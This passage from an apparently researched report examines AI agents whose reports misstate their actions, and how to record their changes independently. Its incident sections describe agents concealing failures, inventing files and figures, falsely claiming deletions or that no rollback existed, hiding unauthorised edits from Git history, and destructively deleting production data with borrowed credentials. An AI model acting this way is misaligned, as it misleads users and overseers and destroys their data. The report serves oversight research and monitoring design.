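| Document did not exist | Invented file saved | 44.5% | 0–70.0% |

The last two averages are calculated from the results for the individual models, because the paper prints slightly higher ones (60.7% and 45.0%).

An invented file is a side effect. The user asked for a download but now has a document that the agent wrote and gave the right name. In some runs, the agent then analysed this file as if it were the real source.

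GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document did not exist, but it did not mention the failed download in 72.5% of the tasks where the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues think its better results probably come from measures against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's system card, a document about its safety testing. This suggests that training can improve reporting, although GPT-5 differs from the other models in many other ways.

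The researchers call the behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition does not require intent, though. It applies whenever

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the final report and *τ* is the actual course of the run. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report describes a success but the run failed. An agent that lost an error message when its history was condensed would meet this definition, as would the agent that misread the login page.

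Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations that don't involve an intent to deceive. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and a tool error often arrives as a short message that the agent may treat as a minor problem.

Some of the runs show more than a mistaken report. An agent looking for a drug's dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific number anyway. In conference slides about the same experiments, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such runs differ from ordinary hallucination because the agent recognises the failure before making something up. That rules out simple ignorance, but the agent could be filling a gap out of habit rather than trying to mislead anyone.

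A better test of intent would give the agent the same information every time and vary only whether the user could discover the failure. If agents left out failures mainly when users could not check, concealment would be a much stronger explanation. There is experimental evidence that agents fail to disclose known problems, but the claim that they intend to deceive is conjecture.

### Asking for a full list of changes

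Asking the agent to list everything it changed addresses selection, because a complete answer must then include the contact date and the client's edit access. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* found that a direct question about the state of the task often recovered a report the agent had omitted, but did not correct a wrong one.

The request can't recover details the agent lost when it condensed its history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent shortens its history before it knows what the user will ask, and that each further round can only discard more. *Beyond Compaction* adds that errors in a shortened history can't be detected from that history alone. If the user in the July case had asked for a full list, the agent would probably have included A1 and A2.

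An agent that has run out of turns can't answer a request for a summary unless somebody restarts it. An agent that assumed a change was made because the system accepted its call will list that change as made, unless the request prompts it to check the system again. An agent also can't list effects it never saw, however the request is worded.

Instructions help only partly when an agent tends to hide failures. Guo and colleagues told three agents not to guess and to report any problems. On the tasks tested, the rate of hidden problems fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. They later gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure, with very uneven results, according to the 2026 slides. The share of unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the file-reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to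 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

Other requests had no effect or made matters worse. Telling GPT-5.5 to be honest made no difference in the scenario with the pending query. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* tested a request for a structured record alongside the answer, with a section for anything unresolved, but the record gave the same account as the prose.

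*The Agent Knew* (2026) compared final reports generated from the same point in a task, varying only the last request. Asking the agent to re-check its report against the actions it had taken increased the number of lies.

These experiments test whether agents admit problems or make false claims, which is narrower than asking them for a full list of changes. A direct test would compare such a list with a state diff and count invented entries as well as missing ones, since an agent pressed for a complete list may add changes it never made.

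## Incidents in which agents misreported what they had changed

Several public incidents show what happens when someone relies on an agent's incorrect report. Experiments can show why a report goes wrong, but they seldom show these consequences. In most of the incidents, the people involved have described both what the agent changed and what it told them.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

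In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded, using the agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had spent nine days "vibe coding", describing what he wanted and having the agent write the program. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr's *Replits new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

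The agent nevertheless deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The SaaStr team had not realised that Replit apps at the time used one database for testing and live data. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the damage. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as writing that it had violated explicit instructions and "destroyed months of work". But it also falsely told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* observes, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. According to the blogger Jack Vanlightly,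 Lemkin then tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

Lemkin is the main source for this incident. Press reports such as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) draw on his posts, so they add little independent evidence. Replit's response supports his main claim. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's behaviour "unacceptable" and announced separate test and live databases within 72 hours. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also mentions fabricated test results and fake data, but only as reported claims.

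SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and of trying to conceal the deletion. It also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may have made up an answer it couldn't look up. Either way, the false answer was dangerous because Lemkin could have believed it, given up, and permanently lost data that still existed.

### Four claims from *Agents of Chaos*

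In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe agents that ran continuously on their own servers in February 2026. Each agent had an email account, file storage, a chat channel and permission to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. They published logs of the conversations and could inspect the servers, so outsiders can check these cases more easily than most.

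In the first case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it and twice approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped the local setup of its mail program, reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had removed only its own access to the mailbox. The owner restored that access by reinstalling the mail software by hand.

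The second case also involved a deletion. Ash had named six members of the lab in a public post without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily logs, then said "the record is gone". Another researcher discovered that this was misleading when Ash acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew who had objected. The text of the current session still contained the names.

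Ash had also offered to prove the removal by showing a diff of the memory file from Git, a version-control system. Such a diff shows the removed lines, so Git must have kept an earlier version of the file, and someone could restore the names from it. Shapira and colleagues consider each of Ash's statements defensible in isolation, but Ash never said which copies it had deleted.

In the third case, a user asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no instruction to stop and announced "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left the two existing programs running. Nothing was lost, and stopping the programs would fix the problem, but the user had to know they existed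 to do that.

In the fourth claim, the agent Mira said it had changed its own behaviour. Another agent had warned Mira that a researcher was probing its files, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with the researcher's requests. The researchers found no such rule in Mira's memory files, so it was unclear whether Mira would follow it in later conversations.

### METR's catalogue and the missing rate

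METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, publishes a larger collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contained 44 cases in June 2026. It includes cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, and leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The steps must be deliberate, so accidentally deleting the wrong folder would not qualify.

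METR scores each of the 44 incidents for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

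Twenty of the incidents come from the system cards of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The cards describe several cases of misreported or hidden work. In one, Opus 4.7 labelled things "prod-verified" (checked on the live system) when they had not been verified. In another, a tool returned nothing and the model invented an elaborate report. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists both and regards them as serious failures.

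The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's Git history. A colleague who distrusted the model's summary and checked the Git history instead would not have found the edits.

In another case, someone asked Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it shut down others as well, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The report adds that, according to Anthropic, nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

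The main source for all of these cases is the company that built the models, and it chose what to publish. METR notes that public material about an incident is often very limited, which makes the incident hard to grade. For the same reason, these cases can't be reconstructed as fully as the deletion at SaaStr, and it is often unclear what the user was first told or whether anybody repaired the damage.

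The catalogue also can't show how often agents misreport their work, because nobody has counted the tasks in which they could have done so. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in ten thousand tasks but very few in a hundred million.

The count of 44 incidents is also incomplete. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones it considered most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and were included only because a company noticed the behaviour and described it in enough detail. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures than other companies do. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

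Incident records, like counts based on developers' complaints, omit false reports that everyone believed. General databases have the same limits. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, but that figure measures only additions to the database and doesn't show how many tasks went well.

By contrast, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* could calculate rates because it ran 9,468 trials and recorded the outcome of each. Those rates apply only to its six small models and deliberately hazardous tasks. Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that a failure is possible, and a single incident is enough to show that.

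### Severe damage, accurately reported

An agent can also describe its actions truthfully after doing far more harm than Ash did. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. A login credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

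The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then took nine seconds to delete the volume holding the production database with a single request to Railway.

The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab shows the same request and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The two accounts confirm what the agent did, but neither can confirm that a guess was the cause, because the agent produced that explanation afterwards.

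Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups and the tokens. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, but Abdelwahab replies that they only appeared to be unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane first restored a copy that was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the remaining data. It later recovered the rest, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted companys entire database gets their data* also reports.

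The agent's account was wrong only in calling the deletion irreversible. The Replit agent had made the same kind of mistake. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database and its automated snapshots at a third company, DataTalks.Club. The company recovered the data a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's cloud support team held internally. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* points out that in all three cases the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. An agent is therefore in a poor position to judge whether a deletion is permanent, even when it reports the deletion accurately.

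The second case, from September 2026, has much weaker support. It comes from a since-deleted Reddit post described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses stock-options data, and to work on copies rather than the original files. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. These pointed to the developer's working files.

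While clearing out the old test copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files behind them. In just over 100 seconds, it removed about 55,550 files, including 48,218 working files. It also destroyed the stored file contents and history in the project's Git repository. The agent then told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." TechRadar mentions suggestions for recovering the files but doesn't report a successful recovery.

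Here, as in the client review, honest reporting is separate from safe action. A more truthful agent would not have saved the 48,218 files, because this one reported the loss without first being caught. Tighter permissions also would not have made Ash's claim about the email more reliable.

Both agents admitted damage that was too large to overlook, and the one at PocketOS did so only when Crane asked. These admissions don't show that either agent would have reported a change as small as one unwanted edit to a budget cell.

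### Which entries would have helped

A manifest compiled at the end of a task would have exposed most of these changes, but often too late to prevent the harm.

| Case | Entry that would have exposed it | Before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | All executive and company records deleted from the live database; earlier checkpoint available | After the deletion, but before Lemkin had to decide whether recovery was possible |
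| Ash and the email | Local mail setup deleted; email still on the provider's server | After Ash lost its access, but before anyone relied on the claim |
| Ash and the names | Names removed from the memory file and daily logs; still in the current session | Before the researcher who objected relied on the claim |
| Ash and the monitored file | Two background programs started, with no end time | Before they had used much of the server's capacity |
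| Mira's new rule | No change to the memory files | Before the next request for files |
| Mythos Preview and Git | Files edited without permission; edits absent from the Git history | After the edits, but before anyone relied on the history |
| Mythos Preview and the jobs | Every job that it stopped, beside the one it had to stop | After |
| PocketOS | Production storage volume deleted | After |
| Junctions | 48,218 files deleted outside the test copy | After |

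The "prod-verified" label is missing from the table because a manifest lists only changes, so it would not include a check that never took place. To find out whether the agent ran the check, someone would have to look in the action log.

A manifest entry comes in time only if someone reads it before the change becomes permanent. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to the API. With that delay, Crane could have read a manifest the next morning and still cancelled the deletion. The entry could also have prevented the harm if Railway had shown it to him and waited for his approval before deleting the volume.

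Software that builds a manifest also has to look up what each identifier or path refers to, preferably before the agent deletes the target. The request to Railway identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so Crane could not have told from an entry copied from it that the volume held his production data. In the junction case, a path could appear to lie inside the test copy even though the file was somewhere else.

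Even a complete list of deleted files may not be enough to restore them. After the junction deletion, Git's index could still list thousands of the missing files by name, but their contents were gone.

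## Recording changes without relying on the agent

A manifest can be only as complete as the records that go into it. These records come from the software that runs the agent, the computer's file system and operating system, databases, and the applications the agent used.

Suppose an agent at a small retailer runs one shell command that edits three files (a price list, a discount table and a settings file), sends the new prices to the company's web shop, and prints "Prices updated". Six kinds of record would describe this command differently.

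| Record | What it contains | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | One command and the text "Prices updated" | The three files and the request | Anyone who can write to the log file, which may include the agent |
| Copy-on-write file system | Three changed files, with the originals intact | The request | Anyone who can write to the stored copies |
| Operating-system trace | The program, the files it wrote and the connection it opened | The old prices | An administrator of the computer |
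| Network record | One request, with its contents if the recorder can read them before encryption | What the shop did with the request | Whoever runs the recorder |
| Change capture in the shop's database | Each price that changed | Emails and other effects outside the database | An administrator of the database |
| The shop's audit log | An import of prices, with the account and the time | Often the old and new prices | The company that runs the shop's software |

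Nothing recorded on the retailer's own computer shows whether the shop published the new prices, rejected half of them or emailed its customers about a sale.

### Tool calls

The software that runs an agent already handles every tool call, so logging the calls takes little extra work. How much an entry shows depends on the tool. A built-in file editor receives the path and the new text, so its entry is an almost complete description of the change. A shell command can start any program, but its entry contains only the command the agent wrote and whatever the program printed.

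*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent blocked from deleting a file with a built-in tool could still delete it through the shell. A recorder attached only to the built-in tools also misses changes made through the shell. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files don't capture changes from shell commands, such as installing a package.

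An entry can also have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, meaning an action appears in the log, from fidelity, meaning the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that shows a database query ran but omits the query's text and result has coverage without fidelity.

The log also needs protection from the agent. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but no edits. Signatures can expose later tampering, but they can't recover an effect that the log never included. A fuller log also increases the privacy risk, since it may contain customer data or passwords.

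### Copies of files

Many coding agents work in folders under Git, which can show the changed lines. But Git doesn't track files outside the project. Among the incidents and demonstrated exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* for which the location was clear, 42% involved harm outside the project. Git also doesn't track files that the developer told it to ignore, which often include secrets and large data files, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Snapshots of a whole disk cover more, but they mix the agent's changes with all other changes to the disk.

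A copy-on-write file system gives the agent its own view of the files. When the agent first writes to a file, the system makes a copy and writes to that instead. The copies then show what changed, and the originals keep the old contents.

For example, AgentFS, from the database company Turso, stores an agent's file changes separately from the user's original folder. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a base layer, which is the original folder, and a delta layer, which is an SQLite database file. When the agent edits a file, AgentFS copies the whole file into the delta layer and makes the edit there. When the agent deletes a file, AgentFS adds a marker that hides the original. The agent sees the two layers combined, so the edit or deletion looks real to it.

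In a demonstration in Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, an agent deletes a README file and reports the deletion. The file still exists outside the session, where Git shows no changes, but a person who joins the session sees that it has been deleted. Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes* describes one command that lists created, modified and deleted files, and another that lists tool calls with their times and outcomes.

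The delta layer covers the folder where the agent starts. AgentFS makes most other folders read-only, but in Turso's demonstration the agent can still write directly to its own settings, a package folder and a folder for the user's local programs. Temporary files also stay writable. If the retailer's settings file were in one of these places, the program would change the real file, and the list of changes would contain two files instead of three.

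Turso estimates that a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs about 1 MB of extra storage. The estimate holds only when the changed files are small, because a one-line edit to a 2 GB file copies all 2 GB. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a similar design, avoids copying the whole file on disks that let two files share their unchanged parts.

AgentFS can also miss tool calls. Turso explains that developers capture an agent's state through a software library, so the record leaves out anything they don't capture that way. Turso describes the sandbox that captures state automatically as "highly experimental". The record is also easy to destroy. To discard a session, Turso tells users to delete its database file, and any program outside the sandbox with access to the file could do the same. A company that needs the record as evidence should keep another copy where neither the agent nor its user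 can change it.

Copy-on-write doesn't cover changes to other people's systems. Wang and Zheng say that discarding a set of file changes in BranchFS, their own file system, does not reverse effects made over the network. If the retailer discarded the edits to the three files, its price list would return to the old prices, but the web shop might keep the new ones.

### Histories and final states

The delta layer, like any comparison of before and after, can miss a change that the agent later reversed. YoloFS, the file system introduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, instead records each creation, deletion and renaming in a journal and marks where each command ended. A reader can then see which command changed which files, even if the agent later reversed the change.

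YoloFS also shows this list to the agent after every command. In 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and restored the files. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but YoloFS, which doesn't let the agent approve its own changes, kept them out of the original files until the user decided.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (October 2026) shows the value of such a history. Fifteen models carried out a routine data-processing task in 90 trials. Each trial took place in a folder with a planted file, while a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, renamed or deleted.

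The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agent's final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them. Agents had expressed some awareness of the risk during 46 of the 62, so lack of awareness doesn't fully explain the omissions. By the end, agents had deleted the code's marker file in six trials and overwritten it in four, but the monitor's history still showed that the code had run.

The file history alone was not enough to confirm that the planted code had run. In one other trial, the agent had saved its own report where the marker would have been, and the planted code had not run. The researchers counted an execution only when both the file history and the command log confirmed it.

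The study used a single agent program and ran three trials per model in each of two conditions, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers also knew which file to watch, whereas a monitor in a real office would record thousands of harmless changes, and somebody would have to separate them from the changes that matter.

### What copying costs

Published measurements disagree on how much recording changes slows file access. Wang and Zheng report that BranchFS creates a separate workspace in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder holds 100 files or 10,000. It read a test file at 19% of normal speed, or 82% in a mode that reads unmodified files directly. It wrote slightly faster than the ordinary file system.

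*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found BranchFS 84% to 85% slower at writing, while YoloFS stayed within about 2% of normal speed. Its tests and Wang and Zheng's used different file and request sizes. BranchFS also waits until the user accepts the changes before securing data on the disk, which makes its writes look faster in Wang and Zheng's test. Each team was testing its own system, so neither comparison is neutral.

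The delay probably matters little to someone waiting for an agent, because a single model call takes 0.1 to 10 seconds by Wang and Zheng's estimate. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) use that waiting time to save the agent's sandbox state, including the memory of running programs. Each save takes 10.83 milliseconds of work. In the coding tasks they analysed, an average step changed only about 0.005% of the file data, so saving just the differences takes far less work than copying everything.

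Some of these systems, such as *Sandlock* (2026), also run without administrator rights. Sandlock can redirect each write itself or have BranchFS do it. Either way, the user can accept, discard or keep the recorded changes when the agent stops.

### Tracing the operating system

A copy of a file doesn't show which program changed it. The operating system has this information because programs must go through its core, the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator record these events without altering the agent, by attaching small, pre-checked programs to them.

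*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines kernel events with the text exchanged between the agent and its model, captured before encryption. To connect the two, the system checks whether the agent started the program, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether file names or web addresses in the reply match those in the event. This would link the retailer's command to the program, the files and the connection.

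Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also follow changes that pass through files. Their system marks the agent's process, every program that a marked process starts, every file that a marked process writes, and any program that later reads a marked file. They write the marks as a row of ones and zeros, *τ*, with one position for each process or file:

*τ*(*t*+1) = *τ*(*t*) ∨ (*τ*(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*))

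*C*(*t*) is a grid showing which way the event at time *t* can pass a mark, for example from the update program to the price list. If the program has a mark, ⊗ passes it to the price list, and ∨ adds the result to the existing marks. An accounting program that opens the price list that night also receives a mark, even though the agent has stopped.

Cui and colleagues tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. Langfuse, which records what an agent application reports about itself, lost the connection at that point. Agent-Warden reconstructed it in all 30 runs of each version on each of two kinds of processor. The researchers designed the task to produce this chain, so the result shows that the method works but not how accurate it would be on a busy computer.

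*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific marks. It gives each request to the model its own label, which passes to the files and programs that the request affects. The three systems slowed their test tasks by a few per cent.

| Study | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% |
| Bao and colleagues | Three similar tasks, five runs each | 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0% |
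| Cui and colleagues | Rapid cycles of starting programs and writing and renaming files | 0.2% to 3.5% |

Tracing also produces a lot to read. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, six coding agents working together generated 3,153 events, even after the researchers' software had merged related ones.

These kernel events identify the file a program wrote but don't preserve the file's old contents, so the retailer would still need the copies from a file system. Agent-Warden also misses some newer or indirect ways of writing files, and it doesn't yet follow network connections. It keeps file marks in memory, so they disappear after a restart and sometimes when memory runs short. When a program ends, its parent process receives the program's mark even if the parent didn't use the program's output, which can create false links.

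Cui and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel or the program that loads the tracer. An agent with ordinary rights can't easily interfere with either, but one with administrator rights could switch the tracer off.

### Databases and business applications

Little of this would help in the client review, where the agent moved a meeting and booked a room through online services. The user's computer would show some network connections but perhaps no changed files. The useful records are on the servers of the calendar, booking and document services.

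Change capture can record changes to a database without relying on the agent. Most large databases write each change to an internal log before they confirm it, and change capture turns that log into a list of inserted, updated and deleted rows. The list includes changes from every program and person that uses the database, but leaves out those that the database cancelled before completion. Change capture requires extra storage and processing.

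The list may lack old values unless an administrator has set the capture to include them, and many capture tools don't list the rows lost when a whole table is deleted. An administrator can also switch the capture off. If the only copy of the log is on the same storage as the data, an agent that deletes that storage, as the one at PocketOS did, deletes the log too.

Agents also make it harder to tell which changes end up in the live data. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate working versions of a database) as people did, and rolled back changes 50 times as often. A change in an abandoned branch never reaches the live data, so a manifest has to identify the branch as well as the row.

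Email, document and customer-record services often keep audit logs for administrators. A typical entry records the account, action, object and time, for example that the user's account gave the client edit access to the agenda at 10:04. The service makes this entry whether the request came from an agent, a browser or a phone. The entry may leave out the old and new text of a document, and the provider decides how long to keep it. Ordinary accounts usually can't edit the log, but the provider could, and an administrator may be able to turn off some logging.

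The research systems described above record what happens on the computer where an agent runs. None measures how many of an office agent's changes would appear in these audit logs, so their good coverage of files is little evidence of how well the logs cover calendars and customer records.

### Who made the change

An audit log can be accurate and still not show who was responsible for a change. Suppose the log of the client-review budget records that the user's account edited a cell at 10:04. The user had the budget open at the time, a scheduled job refreshes it every hour under her login, and two agents were also using her login to work for her. Any of the four could have made the edit.

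If each agent and the job had separate accounts, the log would show which one was responsible. But an agent may carry out several tasks in a morning, so the user also needs a task identifier, a code included in every call made for one task. The software that runs the agent should add this code, because the model may omit it.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that links each tool call to a session, a plan and a capability token, which is a credential for a limited set of actions. AgentFS gives every session an identifier, which a developer can set to match a task's name. These identifiers are most useful when the receiving application also stores them. If its audit log can store only an account name, somebody has to match each entry to a task by the time of the change and the object changed. That may not be enough if two agents edited the same budget in the same minute.

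Separate workspaces can solve much of the problem for files. Wang and Zheng give each agent its own branch and hide the other branches from it, so the changes in a branch come from one agent. The original is read-only while the branches exist, which prevents conflicts but also stops people from editing it until the agents finish.

Scheduled jobs are harder to trace because the operating system starts them, sometimes after the agent has stopped. A tracer that follows only programs started by the agent will miss them. Bao and colleagues tested a scheduled job that opened a network connection. Their label stayed on the file the agent wrote, and when the scheduler later ran that file, the label connected the job to the original request. They tried only two such delayed effects and have not measured how often labels reach the wrong program or get lost.

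Separate accounts also fail when an agent uses someone else's credentials. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with an access token it had found in an unrelated file, so a log that identified users by their tokens would have pointed to the token's owner. A trace on the computer running the agent could still have connected the request to the agent.

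## Comparing the state before and after a task

Most published experience with state diffs comes from benchmarks, which use them to score agents automatically. Producing a manifest takes nearly the same steps, but the output must list the changes rather than only score the run.

### Seven steps on a five-row table

Suppose the small retailer tells its agent, "Raise the price of the desk lamp to 24 euros." The agent does so, and also raises the price of the floor lamp from 60 to 65 euros. Meanwhile, the shop's software runs a routine stock check on the light bulbs and records the time of the check in their row.

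| ID | Product | Price before | Price after | Stock check before | Stock check after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Desk lamp | 20 | 24 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 102 | Floor lamp | 60 | 65 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 103 | Wall lamp | 35 | 35 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 104 | Lampshade | 12 | 12 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 105 | Light bulbs | 4 | 4 | 09:00 | 10:00 |

A program would find the extra price change as follows:

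1. Copy the table before the agent starts.
2. Let the agent run.
3. Copy the table again as soon as the agent stops.
4. Normalise both copies, which means dropping fields that change by themselves and putting the rows in a fixed order.
5. Match the rows by ID and list every row that is new, missing or different, with the old and new values.
6. Subtract the changes that the request calls for.
7. Classify the rest.

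If *D* is the list from step 5 and *E* is the set of expected changes, step 6 gives two results:

unexpected = *D* ∖ *E*

missing = *E* ∖ *D*

Here, step 4 drops the stock-check times, so *D* contains only the desk lamp's change from 20 to 24 and the floor lamp's change from 60 to 65. *E* contains only the desk lamp's change, so the floor lamp's change is unexpected and nothing is missing. If the agent had typed 42 instead of 24, the desk lamp would appear as both unexpected and missing, because the change to 42 would not be in *E* and the change to 24 would not be in *D*. The comparison catches this error only if *E* includes the new value. A looser rule that the desk lamp's price may change would also allow 42.

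Step 7 needs information from outside the table. The change to the floor lamp could be a collateral change by the agent, a downstream effect of a pricing rule, or a colleague's edit. A call in the action log that updates row 102 would show that the agent made the change.

For *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) built a program of this kind to measure the damage agents do in a simulated company's databases. Copying the whole customer-service database, with 18 tables and 10,633 rows, took 0.304 seconds. At that size, a company could practically make both copies for every task, though a live database may be thousands of times larger.

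Khurdi replayed the same actions on five fresh copies of the database and found that only the fields recording the current time differed, so those were safe to drop from the comparison. Dropping every field that holds a date or time would be much worse because, in the client review, it would remove both the altered next-contact date and the meeting's new time.

The expected changes are also easy to describe badly. Khurdi's program tests each rule against the row's state after the task, so a rule must identify the row by something the task doesn't change. A rule that allows a price change in "the row priced at 20 euros" would no longer match the desk lamp once it cost 24, and the program would report the user's requested edit as damage. When a rule is missing, the program reports too much rather than too little, which is preferable in a manifest.

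Khurdi gives each remaining change a severity based on the tool that made it, and gives the run the severity of its worst change. One agent reassigned 189 customer cases unrelated to its task, but the run still counted as low severity because each reassignment was rated low. A manifest that sorted its entries by severity in this way would also need to show how many records were affected.

### How AppWorld and tau-bench score a final state

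One of Advani's datasets came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps. AppWorld has a set of tests for each task, which it runs on the state of the apps. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that these tests accept different routes to a correct result but still detect collateral changes. If the task is to pay a friend back, the tests could require one new payment of the right amount and fail the run if a contact or another payment had also changed. It wouldn't matter whether the agent found the friend through the contact list or an old message.

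In tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of tool calls that does what the customer wants. Chen (2026) explains in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that the scoring function runs these calls on a reset copy of the database, then computes a hash, a short code based on the copy's entire contents. It compares this hash with that of the database the agent left. It also searches the agent's replies for specific text, such as a refund amount.

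Comparing hashes would catch the change to the floor lamp's price, since the reference solution leaves it at 60 euros. But mismatched hashes show only that something differs, so a manifest built on them couldn't list the changes. An exact match also requires every task to have a single correct final state. If booking either of two free rooms would be correct, the comparison would still mark one of them wrong.

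### Why a goal check misses collateral changes

It's simpler to check only whether the goal holds. For the retailer, that means checking that the desk lamp costs 24 euros, which it does. This check doesn't read row 102, so it can't reveal a change to the floor lamp.

Khurdi shows how often this matters in one task. The user asks an agent to reopen an incident in the IT department's records and to advance a request for a technical change. That request needs approval from an advisory board, and the records contain none, so the agent should only reopen the incident. The benchmark that supplies the task has its own goal checks, which test whether the incident is open again and the change request is still at the same stage.

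Three of the models Khurdi tested produced 20 damage events on this task. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's stage unchanged but edited the request's description, closing notes or implementation plan, or a work note on the incident. The goal checks passed all 18. Khurdi's full released results contain 58 damage events on this task. The checks passed the 21 that left the stage unchanged and failed the 37 that changed it.

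"Damage" is a strong word for some of these edits. Khurdi's rules for this task allow only one kind of change, so they would flag a helpful note on the incident as well as a rewritten implementation plan. But the split between 21 and 37 doesn't depend on how bad the edits were, because the goal checks did not cover any other field.

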